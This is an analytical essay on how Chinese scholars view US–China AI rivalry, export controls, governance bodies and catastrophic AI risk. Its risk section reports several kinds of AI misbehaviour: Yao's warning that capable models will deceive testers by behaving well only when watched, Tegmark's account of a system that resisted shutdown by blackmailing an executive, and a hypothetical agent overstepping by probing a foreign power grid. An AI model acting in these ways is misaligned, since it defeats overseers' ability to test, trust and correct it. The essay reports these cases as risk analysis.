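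The team concluded that China was behind the United States in most fields, level with it in a few and ahead in very few. Both countries would lose from decoupling, but China's losses "may be greater at present".

The argument rests largely on China's dependence on foreign suppliers for the machines that print circuits onto chips, advanced design software and core aircraft parts. Wang thought quick breakthroughs in chipmaking might be unrealistic. An American supplier that loses a Chinese customer loses revenue but can still make its product, whereas a Chinese factory that loses access to a machine it cannot replace may have to stop production. The qualifier "at present" matters because this disadvantage would shrink as China developed substitutes.

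China and the United States were closer in AI than in aerospace. Wang saw no "generational" gap in software, models or algorithms, because so much of the technology was open source. Large amounts of data had helped China lead in facial recognition, speech recognition and reading medical images. The United States led in original research, AI chips, computing power, drug development and military uses.

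Talent was one of China's main weaknesses. Its universities had begun adding AI degrees only in 2018, and most of its best researchers worked in the United States after studying there. According to The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?*, the team estimated that only 10 percent returned. Wang also complained that Chinese agencies coordinated poorly and took different positions in different international bodies.

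The Chinese report came out ten months before ChatGPT, and neither it nor the English version discusses large language models. The report's list of China's strengths in AI is therefore more dated than its account of chips and talent.

### Why the report disappeared

The institute posted the report on WeChat on Sunday 30 January 2022, and Chinese media and analysts shared it. Lo's South China Morning Post article opened with the warning that China would lose more. The report was taken down the following Thursday, after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had covered it, according to Asia Times. The China Project says it was online for less than a day, which conflicts with the other accounts. On Friday a WeChat notice said the author had deleted it, and the institute gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

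The notice suggests that the institute removed its own post but doesn't show whether anyone told it to. Denis Simon, an American specialist in Chinese science policy, told Normile that the reasons were probably political, since a Peking University report had called China vulnerable. The China Project suggests that the team also created a problem by openly asking whether China could find its own technological path without the United States as a guide, which cast doubt on the country's plans for self-reliance.

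Both explanations are guesses, but the timing suggests that foreign coverage contributed to the report's removal. It stayed online for about four days while Chinese readers shared it, and came down once it became an international story about Chinese weakness.

Wang's later English text supports this reading to some extent. It gave the same overall assessment of the two countries' strengths but left out the statement that China would lose more. China-US Focus, a website for commentary on US–China relations, published it in early 2023, and a Peking University website also carried it. Wang could apparently still describe China's weaknesses to foreign readers, at least without the most quotable conclusion. Simon spoke at the institute in April 2025 on the role of technology in US–China relations.

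### Wang's forecast and the chips of 2026

Wang predicted that Washington would practise "precision decoupling". It would withhold core technologies that China could not make itself, but relax controls where the two countries were evenly matched or the goods were simple. China's own push for self-reliance would add to the separation and produce "two-way decoupling".

A dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026 fits the second prediction especially well. The US government allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but withheld more advanced chips. Under the terms described in CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by Fudan researchers, the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Nvidia had delivered none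 by late May, because although Washington had partly reopened the trade, China was reluctant to depend on it.

The same researchers report that Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had reportedly fallen from over 20 percent to about 5 percent. These figures show that the United States suffered losses and that China developed substitutes, as Wang expected. They do not show which country lost more, because much of China's loss would consist of models its laboratories could not train or had to train later.

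### What the institute works on now

The institute now treats AI mainly as part of American policy towards China. In September 2025 it held a seminar on technology competition under Trump. One session compared the two countries in AI, aerospace, semiconductors, biomanufacturing and critical minerals, which include most of the 2022 report's subjects and two new ones. A December seminar dealt with export controls, including China's controls on rare earths (metals used in many electronic products), and American restrictions on basic scientific exchange.

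The Peking University institute's annual review lists 45 issues of its three short report series for 2025 without giving their titles, so it is hard to tell how many were about AI. The institute also reposts its fellows' outside writing, such as *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens* (Zhao, 2024). Zhao Minghao is a Fudan professor and a senior research fellow at the institute. Its most detailed recent work on AI itself may come from his colleagues, such as Qi Haotian, who writes about the military uses of AI.

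In a December 2025 talk, Pang Xun, who directs a Peking University laboratory on global political risk, examined fear and anger in Chinese and American media and described an "anxiety spiral" between the two countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan describes a similar spiral in technology policy.

### Fudan's centre and its journal

Cai is deputy director of Fudan's AI governance centre, CGAIG. The university's president, Jin Li, has led the centre since it opened in July 2025. Its stated purpose is to link Shanghai with the rest of the world through research, training and dialogue.

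In May 2026 Jiang Tianjiao, who works at both CGAIG and the Fudan Development Institute, joined Tsinghua's Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao for a podcast episode on AI and US–China relations, according to CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026).

CGAIG has quickly become part of Chinese diplomacy towards developing countries. As China's representative institution, it helped launch a UN-supported network of training centres in Geneva in July 2026, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). Another part of Fudan, its School of International Relations and Public Affairs, runs the secretariat of an alliance of Global South think tanks, as Wang Xin reported in *Secretariat for Global South alliance launched in Shanghai* (2025).

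The centre's journal, *Global AI Innovative Governance*, first appeared on 17 July 2026. Chen edits it with Cai, according to CGAIG's *The First Issue of Global AI Innovative Governance Officially Released* (2026). The first issue has eight articles on subjects such as the UN, European regulation, data security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Two titles mention the Global South, and none mentions rivalry with the United States.

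In the foreword, Jin calls for original research that compares countries and goes beyond "general appeals". He also wants the journal to advance a Chinese approach to AI governance that can contribute to international debate. These aims are compatible if the editors will publish criticism of the Chinese approach, but one issue is too little to show whether they will. The opening article, by Li Yan of CICIR, acknowledges the obstacles to governance. Li argues that governance falls far short of what AI requires, and proposes starting with small areas of agreement that could later support larger institutions.

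### Cai Cuihong on the search for security

Cai has studied cyberspace and US–China relations for much of her career and has held visiting posts at Yale and Berkeley. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, China Daily published *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), in which she argued that the harder each side seeks safety through technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create, unless they share some guardrails.

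The argument resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. If Washington restricts chip exports to stay ahead, Beijing sees an attempt to hold China down and spends more on its own chips and models. Each government then worries that safety rules will slow its companies, and neither wants to tell the other about failures. Meanwhile, AI systems spread faster than the rules for them. A criminal group could then use an American or Chinese model to attack a power grid in either country.

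Cai stresses that many risks become visible only after companies have deployed a system widely and across borders. A technological lead gives little protection against such risks, and racing leaves less time to find them. She also points to an economic cost, because once AI is part of ordinary products and factories, almost any trade between the two countries can look like a security threat.

Whether shared guardrails would solve the problem depends on what each government wants. If both would prefer common rules to a lead without rules, reassurance and good communication may be enough. If either would rather have the lead, it has a reason to break its promises, and the other has a reason to expect that. Cai's account fits the second case better. She expects Washington to keep its hold on key technologies and its influence over international rules, and she says Beijing will not accept safety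 frameworks that the United States defines alone.

American officials can also reply that their lead makes talks possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". This doesn't fully answer Cai, who never asks either country to stop competing but sees the pursuit of advantage as the reason guardrails are needed. It does suggest that Washington sees its lead as a basis for agreeing on them.

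### Three conditions for cooperation

Cai sets three conditions for cooperation that seem designed for two governments that distrust each other.

The first is reciprocity. The two countries could compare methods for classifying risks, testing models, reporting incidents and detecting deepfakes. China would not treat one country's test results as an international standard or accept "intrusive audits" of a model's training data, engineering details or weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour).

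The limit on audits would protect secrets on both sides, but it would make some promises hard to check. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and test, so China would give up relatively little by letting outsiders examine them. The limit matters more for American companies' closed models, any models that Chinese companies keep private, and all training data.

Cai's second condition is a limit on the subject matter. She would include cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want governments to use safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. But the two lists overlap. A freely available model that can write malicious software is both an open-source product and a cyberattack risk, and the two governments would probably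 disagree about which list it belongs on.

The third condition, openness, means that AI governance should not be limited to a few powerful countries. Cai gives roles to the UN, technical standards bodies, BRICS and other groupings, and wants China and the United States to help developing countries with computing power, data and training. Openness would make the rules more widely acceptable, but it could also slow down urgent bilateral work, such as agreeing on how to report an accident. The two governments might reasonably start alone and bring in others later.

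By August, Cai was warning in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), that core models, training data, advanced chips and military uses were unlikely to become main areas of cooperation soon. She still saw room for shared tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, and for promises not to use AI against hospitals or power grids.

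Cai's writing for Chinese academics can be much harsher about Washington. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (2025) ("The 'warlike' strategy of US technology competition with China"), she and Wang Biye argue that the United States applies methods of war, including attrition, denial and punishment, to technology in order to preserve its hegemony. Her Guancha.cn interview was also for Chinese readers but is fairly balanced, so she is not simply moderate in English and hostile in Chinese. In the interview, she says that American departments, companies and parties disagree about how to compete with China, and that local protests against data centres are mostly about water, electricity and jobs.

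### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is more interested in how the United States and China develop AI than in what they could agree on. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu compares their routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Lu begins by noting that some researchers think AGI requires a new understanding of intelligence, while many companies expect to approach it by building larger models with more data and computing power. Lu argues that both groups give the state too small a role. Nobody knows which method will work, when it will succeed or what it will do to society, so markets may invest heavily in one method and find it hard to change course. Lu thinks governments should make it possible to keep exploring for a long time at an acceptable cost, without picking the winning technology.

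| | American "model-centric path" | Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path" |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Better frontier models | AI throughout industry and public services |
| Who leads | A few large technology companies | The state as coordinator, with many companies |
| Main strength | Fast breakthroughs and global influence | Stability and control |
| Main risk | Dependence on one technical route | High coordination costs and uncertain breakthroughs |

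Lu says neither path is simply better. Lu notes that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and that recent plans focus on computing networks and uses such as manufacturing.

The labels are confusing because the United States is building infrastructure too. One of Lu's main examples of the American path is Stargate, a huge programme of data centres. Lu's distinction makes more sense as one of purpose. American companies build computing centres largely to create and sell the most capable models, while Chinese plans emphasise spreading AI through the economy.

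### What Chinese laboratories do in 2026

China's best-known AI laboratories are trying to build frontier models, so Lu's contrast does not describe them. It does fit some Chinese companies, which concentrate on industrial uses and leave the race for the strongest general model to the Americans. MegaRobo Technologies, for example, automates experiments for drug and semiconductor companies.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, drew intense attention in the United States in the summer of 2026 because it could handle complex tasks at a low price. Its developers acknowledged that it was still behind the strongest American models. According to CGAIG's researchers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The real gap could be larger, because users may not notice differences that matter in very difficult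 work. Still, a country mainly interested in applications would have little reason to build models so close to the best American ones.

The White House has also accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If true, this is further evidence that Chinese developers want frontier abilities and are looking for cheaper ways to get them.

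DeepSeek follows both paths. It builds general models that compete with American ones, and it has made its V4 model work on Huawei's chips and other Chinese hardware. This helps DeepSeek and supports the government's aim of a domestic computing industry.

Cai rejects a strict division between American frontier research and Chinese applications as "excessively binary". She told Guancha.cn that the two countries' paths were converging, with the United States investing in power grids and industrial uses while China strengthened its chips, basic research and frontier models. Four months earlier, she had told Asia Experts Forum that America pushes the boundaries of frontier models while China excels at scaling and diffusion. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one describes each country's strengths and the later one describes where each is heading.

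Lu's contrast therefore fits government policy better than it fits laboratories. Even in government policy, the difference may reflect constraints rather than choice. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, although this excludes Chinese public spending. A country with less private capital and fewer advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on cheaper models and practical uses, whatever its philosophy. If Chinese companies get more computing power and spend most of it on larger frontier models, scarcity was probably the main reason for the difference.

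### The journal of the Shanghai Institutes

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) treats AI as one part of a broader contest. Its Chinese-language journal also publishes scholars from other cities, including Zhu and Ling (2025) of Nanjing University. In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), they identify technology as the focus of American competition policy. They doubt that Washington can sustain this policy, because its allies have their own interests and Americans increasingly disagree about China.

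Events in 2026 only partly support them. Washington approved the H200 sales, but a House committee advanced a bill to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

In a more recent article, Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences are less confident that American pressure will fade. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* ("US–China strategic stalemate under Trump 2.0 and China's strategic planning"), expect a long stalemate on several levels, from bilateral relations to global institutions. They think it could lead either to steadier relations or to confrontation, depending largely on what the two governments choose. They hope for "constructive strategic stability", a phrase close to the one the two presidents endorsed in May.

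In China, "stalemate" refers to the second stage of Mao Zedong's theory of protracted war, in which a weaker side first defends itself, then holds the enemy to a stalemate and finally counterattacks. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, uses the same sequence to describe competition over chips, but he expects the counterattack to begin within about five years.

### Di Dongsheng's plan to win the rest of the world

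Di has frequent exchanges with China's economic planning agency, foreign ministry and industry ministry, according to Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing. In a September 2025 essay, which Sinification translated as *China's AI Strategy* (Di), he compares America's hope for superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. Lu draws a similar contrast but says that neither path is simply better, while Di wants to know how China can win.

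He divides the contest into computing power, algorithms and data. On computing power, he argues that badly designed American sanctions pushed China into building its own supply chain, and that American electricity supply is growing too slowly. On algorithms, he thinks the two countries compete mainly for talented people. Like Wang Jisi, he worries that high American salaries will draw away the best Chinese researchers. He also claims that Chinese people have an inborn ethnic gift for mathematics, but offers only photographs of Olympiad winners and AI teams as evidence.

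Di expects data and cash flow to be decisive. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States. The country whose AI serves most of them would collect more data and income, improve its systems faster and attract still more users. He therefore argues that China should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI in these countries, "even at a loss if necessary". The products he lists include self-driving cars, household robots, medical systems and "even military operational systems". He compares the plan to Mao's strategy of taking the countryside and then surrounding the cities.

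The plan makes some sense, because cheap goods have helped Chinese manufacturers win foreign markets before, and a hospital that has trained its staff on one company's system may be slow to switch. The United States is trying something similar with its 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies and partners.

Di's support for free, open-source models conflicts with his desire for data and income. A company in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers may send neither data nor money to China. China would gain influence over software tools and might sell more chips or cloud services, but it would not automatically get the cycle of improvement that Di describes. Hosted services would bring in data and income, but they would need far more Chinese computing power and give foreign governments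 more reason to worry about where their citizens' data went.

Selling at a loss is also risky because it could start a subsidy contest with a richer rival and would strengthen the American argument that Chinese AI exports serve the state's strategic aims. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS adds in the introduction to the translation that China may have an AI bubble of its own, though its economy tolerates inefficiency and falling profits. Di expects the American bubble to burst by 2030 and says much less about a possible Chinese one.

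### Where they agree and differ

| Scholar | What matters most in the contest | Effect of American restrictions | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jisi | Core technologies and talent | Both sides lose; in 2022, China probably more | Hardly discussed |
| Cai Cuihong | Frontier ability and how widely AI spreads | Higher costs first, possible gains later | Partners in making rules, and recipients of help |
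| Lu Chuanying | The state's ability to coordinate long-term work | Not assessed | Not discussed |
| Di Dongsheng | Data and income from other countries | Pushed China to build its own supply chain | Markets to win |

None of these scholars defends American export controls, and most treat them as an attempt to hold China back. They disagree about how well the controls work. Di thinks they have already failed. Cai is more careful. She told Guancha.cn, a popular Chinese website, that pressure does not automatically make China stronger and could even entrench its disadvantage if companies duplicate one another's work or make inferior substitutes. She said this more than four years after Peking University's report disappeared, so scholars can evidently still discuss China's weaknesses in public. Her version is conditional, however, and she doesn't say that China would lose more than the United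 States.

Support for the UN is strongest among the governance specialists. Cai names it first among the bodies that should have a role, and Li Yan calls it the most authoritative platform. Di pays it no attention. Views also differ somewhat on how much the two largest powers should do by themselves. Cai warns against a closed club. According to AI Safety in China, a CICIR essay from the same week argued that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world towards an effective framework. Sun Chenghao of CISS takes a middle position. He thinks no framework can work without both countries, but he rejects a "G2" in which they would run global governance together.

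The scholars who write about developing countries give very different reasons why these countries matter. Cai and CGAIG talk about training, shared tools and a say in the rules. Di describes a "land-grabbing" contest for customers and data. Both approaches could involve the same cheap Chinese model, so a government offered one would learn more from the contract than from the speeches. It could check whether its data must leave the country, whether it can run the system without the Chinese supplier, and how the price will change when the subsidy ends.

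## How governance scholars assess catastrophic risk

Chinese governance scholars also ask whether AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society or all of humanity. Such harm would cross borders, which gives scholars in rival countries a reason to talk. Some worry most about loss of control, others about accidents between states, misuse or social upheaval.

### Xue Lan at the US Capitol

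Xue Lan of Tsinghua's I-AIIG took part in a public panel on catastrophic AI risk, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that Xue and Zeng Yi joined online from China, where it was already 30 April, the date that Chinese accounts give. The other panellists were Max Tegmark, who had spoken at CnAISDA's launch in Paris, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Sanders was departing from the usual view of both American parties, which treat AI as a race against China.

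Sanders asked whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark thought the risk was probably a lot higher than 20 percent, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively to deal with the threat. Xue said their efforts were fragmented and "not very effective", according to the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. He gave three reasons: people cannot foresee all the risks, the technology changes faster than its governance, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design guardrails together.

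Xue gave no estimate of the chance of extinction and, according to the transcript, never mentioned it. Several accounts attributed more to him than he said. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought warnings like Hinton's were not overstated. Responsible Statecraft listed existential risks and rapid job loss as part of Xue's complaint about the international response, though he had named neither. I-AIIG's own report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), says the four agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome. Zeng gave better evidence of Xue's view when he said on the panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence.

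Xue mainly proposed "safe zones", areas in which China and the United States could cooperate despite their rivalry. Because an unsafe system in one country endangers others, Chinese and American scientists could develop safety standards and protocols together. He also called the idea of a US–China race inaccurate, since a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in front. This is his weakest argument, because the two current leaders can still race each other even if another country might overtake them, and Xue himself later described a "global race" for the best safe and reliable model.

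Two weeks later I-AIIG posted its own version of Xue's answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the transcript, Xue describes AI as a change that people must learn to "cope with". The institute's version has "embrace" instead, and does not include his statement that China recognises the risks of AI. I-AIIG may have used his prepared text, because its version also includes a question from Sanders about geopolitical rivalry as the "elephant in the room", which does not precede Xue's answer in the transcript. The substance is otherwise much the same.

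### What Xue told *People's Daily*

Xue was much more direct about loss of control in an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July. In Pekingnology's English translation, he divided the risks of AI into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control "the most concerning". He thought the first two kinds of risk had already begun to appear, while the wider social effects were only starting because few parts of society used AI on a large scale.

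He also mentioned growing concern that frontier models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and said people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described a system that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody knows how capable it will become, and said that stage "must be avoided". Krueger had told Sanders in April that leading companies were already trying to automate AI research.

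Xue spoke more plainly about this danger in the Party's newspaper than in front of an American senator, partly because Sanders did not ask him about it. The subject was also politically safe by July, since Xi had called for measures against loss of control about two weeks earlier.

Between April and July, Xue changed how he described the Chinese and American governments more than how he described the danger. In April he said that China's rules still had "weaknesses and problems here and there", and he presented the United States as a partner. In July he praised Xi's foresight and the Party's adaptability, and saw little reason to expect more from Washington at present. He also said that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop large frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Sanders about the race.

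Xue was more sceptical about the technology when speaking to an academic audience. In his speech on AI and the history of the car, he questioned forecasts that artificial general intelligence would arrive within two or three years and inevitably bring trillions of dollars in growth. He said many companies had invested heavily in AI and earned far less than they expected. This scepticism is compatible with his fear of self-improving systems, because a model could be dangerous inside a laboratory long before hospitals or haulage companies learned to use it.

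### Scientists who fear losing control

Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, has given some of the starkest warnings about AI from China. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by MIRI, he said in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once the models became intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". Sanders quoted him in April alongside Hinton.

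Deception matters so much because testers judge a model mainly by its behaviour. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave well only until the test is over, so a good result is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Tegmark described to the panel an experiment in which an AI system learned that it faced shutdown. It found emails about an executive's affair and threatened to reveal them, although nobody had told it to use blackmail. The theory behind such cases is that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards.

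Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. He convened the first meeting, near Oxford in 2023, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the participants' warning that uncontrolled frontier AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

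The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The core argument, according to Tsinghua AIR's Chinese account, was that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for everyone and that scientists have not yet developed the means to control advanced systems. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for assuring safety and support independent research on verification. A later meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception and with AI systems that escape human control. Yao, Hinton, Xue and Fu Ying attended, according to the organisers' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

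The same few Chinese scholars have signed most of the international warnings. The table draws on signatory lists from the Center for AI Safety and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, MIRI's compilation, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, which reported that Yao and Zhang had signed the superintelligence statement.

| Statement | What its signatories supported | Chinese signatories include |
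|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in giant AI experiments | Zeng Yi |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a global public good | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and, by Zeng's account, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan |

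The last statement had almost 65,000 signatures when the Future of Life Institute reported on it, so a signature is evidence of broad agreement with one demand but very weak evidence of how likely the signatory thinks disaster is.

The scientists also disagree about where the danger comes from. Zeng told Sanders that AI is "a mirror". His institute in Beijing had identified 94 classes of safety threat, and he said each had a counterpart in human society because the systems learn from human data. He therefore disagreed with Krueger's bleak view of superintelligence and hoped that people who treated animals better could teach AI to be altruistic. Better examples might prevent bad behaviour if it comes mainly from human examples, but if it comes from pursuing a goal, as in Tegmark's account of the blackmail, a system trained on kinder data might still resist shutdown. The human parallels Zeng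 described don't settle which explanation is right, since people also scheme to protect their goals.

Zeng added that perfectly safe AI may be impossible, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results rule out a general method for answering every question about every possible program, but not a proof that one particular program is safe in one particular respect. The more practical obstacle, which Krueger and Tegmark described, is that researchers understand very little of what happens inside large models.

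Scholars also disagree about how much effort safety deserves. At a July 2024 forum in Shanghai organised by Concordia AI, Zhang Ya-Qin suggested devoting 10 percent of AI research and development to safety, while Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Yao and several other Chinese academics had earlier signed a statement asking developers to commit 30 percent of their research budgets. The difference between 10 percent and one third would matter a great deal to a company short of advanced chips.

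### Failures mistaken for attacks

An AI system under human control could still cause a disaster between two nuclear powers. In *Beyond the AI Race*, a May 2026 paper, Xiao Qian of CISS warns that one government may mistake another's technical failure for a deliberate act. The failure might come from a model's false output, biased data or an unintended interaction between two systems. AI also works so fast that officials have little time to find out what happened.

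An AI agent that manages a Chinese company's computers could misread an instruction and start probing the network of an American electricity supplier. To engineers there, this would look like preparation for a cyberattack. If an automated defence retaliated against the Chinese company, Beijing might then see an American attack, even though neither government had decided anything.

Xiao thinks talk of a race makes this more likely, because it rewards speed, discourages information sharing and makes even precautions look aggressive. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic at present and proposes more modest steps, including exercises in which officials work through a system failure, talks on terminology, and exchanges on safety testing and incidents.

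The exercises may be the most useful of these, since they would teach officials to consider an accident before a real one happens. Xiao does not resolve a weakness in communication during an incident. A government that had attacked would also blame a malfunction, so others would believe the explanation only with evidence such as the system's logs, which might reveal a good deal about the network they came from.

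Xiao sometimes uses stronger language. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she says the two countries share a responsibility not to jointly contribute to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, she calls safety a test of whether they can still cooperate at all. But in *Beyond the AI race*, an article for the China Watch think tank with almost the same title as her May paper, she judges AI by how many countries and people share in its opportunities. She signed the May paper as a CISS scholar and the China Watch article as vice dean of I-AIIG, and the emphasis of each suits the corresponding institute.

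CISS's founding chair, Fu Ying, also sees the relationship between the two governments as central. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. She explains her reasoning more fully in the essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which discusses events up to September 2025. Much of the essay is about *The Age of AI*, a book by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

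Fu argues that AI can follow rules and optimise outcomes but cannot experience the moral shock that leads people who have seen war to reject it. She therefore thinks it is dangerous to let AI make decisions that depend on such judgement. She discusses the book's point that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. She also reports Hinton's fear that AI may control people, but does not say how likely she thinks this is.

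She states her own position most clearly on politics. She says that the choices of China and the United States will decide much of the technology's future, and that humanity will suffer if they fail to cooperate. She blames Washington for restricting Chinese technology and showing little interest in talks. Her complaint about talks is partly out of date, since the two governments agreed in 2026 to resume them.

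On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, CICIR published an essay on relations with the United States. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. It cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of how quickly AI was advancing.

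This makes loss of control a problem for security officials even if they think human extinction is far-fetched. An uncontrolled system could do enormous damage by disrupting payments or helping someone make a pathogen, without becoming smarter than everyone who might stop it. The essay is not official policy, and its timing suggests it was meant to support the summit. Still, an institute in China's security apparatus was willing to name loss of control as a danger that China shares with its main rival.

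### AI safety as a global public good

The Venice scientists took the phrase "global public good" from economics. Scholars in China had applied it to AI safety a few months earlier, in a working report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) credits that report to Wang, Jia, Zhao and others. The report may be the 2024 paper for which ChinaTalk named Xue as lead author. The Chinese scholars addressed governance in general, including reliability and fairness, while the Venice group concentrated on preventing catastrophe. The 2025 paper, written by a group that includes scholars from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains the concept and its problems in more detail.

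Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can keep people from using them. The table gives AI examples of this classification.

| | A supplier can exclude others | A supplier cannot exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves less for others | Private good: time on a powerful computer | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
| Use leaves as much for others | Club good: a secret method for testing models | Public good: a published method for testing models |

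Knowledge about safety fits the category of public goods well. If a laboratory in Beijing publishes a way to detect deception, a laboratory in California can use it without taking it away from anyone. Xue made a similar point in *People's Daily* about data, contrasting it with oil, which is gone once burned. A lower risk of a global accident is also a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including countries that did nothing to bring it about.

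That creates an incentive to let others pay. Suppose the detection method would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five countries. Together they would gain $20 million, but any country that paid alone would lose $6 million. If all five shared the cost equally, each would pay $2 million for a net gain of $2 million. A country that refused while the other four paid would gain the full $4 million, but if every country refused for that reason, nobody would develop the method.

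The problem disappears if one country has enough at stake. If the method were worth $12 million to China, China would gain by paying for all of it, whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position with some kinds of AI safety. But they warn that powers acting separately could still race each other and undo part of the benefit.

The scholars leave the question of who should pay to further research, but they describe three kinds of public good that suggest different answers. Some goods, such as a breakthrough in proving that software behaves correctly, need only one success, so it would make sense to fund the best laboratories. Others, such as disease control, depend on the weakest participant, so rich countries would have reason to pay for monitoring in poor ones. A third group, which includes common testing standards, depends on everyone's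 combined effort, which suggests sharing the cost.

Preventing loss of control seems to depend largely on the least careful developer, because even a very good safety method is little help if one developer with a powerful model ignores it. Publishing the method gives every developer access to it, but each still has to spend time and computing power on using it, and may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

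Sharing may also be unwise in some cases, because tools that help engineers understand and supervise a model can also help them build a more capable one. Blomquist and colleagues think procedures for reporting incidents, shutdown mechanisms and some tests are easier to separate from capabilities than research on aligning advanced systems. Rivals would probably find it easiest to cooperate on the first group, though alignment research includes some of the problems that worry Yao most.

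Some governance scholars also object on political grounds to making AI safety everyone's responsibility, because the few companies and states that build the most dangerous systems may then escape theirs. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries must act but some must do more than others. Applied to AI, that principle would probably place most of the burden on American and Chinese developers.

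### Jobs, development and suspicion of safety rules

Some scholars see a more pressing danger in what AI does to society when it works as intended. Di Dongsheng, who wants China to win foreign markets for its AI, expects the technology to create abundance but fears a society divided between people who control AI and people whom it controls. Di thinks a job could become a privilege rather than a right, which could increase social conflict. Which great powers prosper would then depend on whether their institutions are flexible enough to absorb such shocks.

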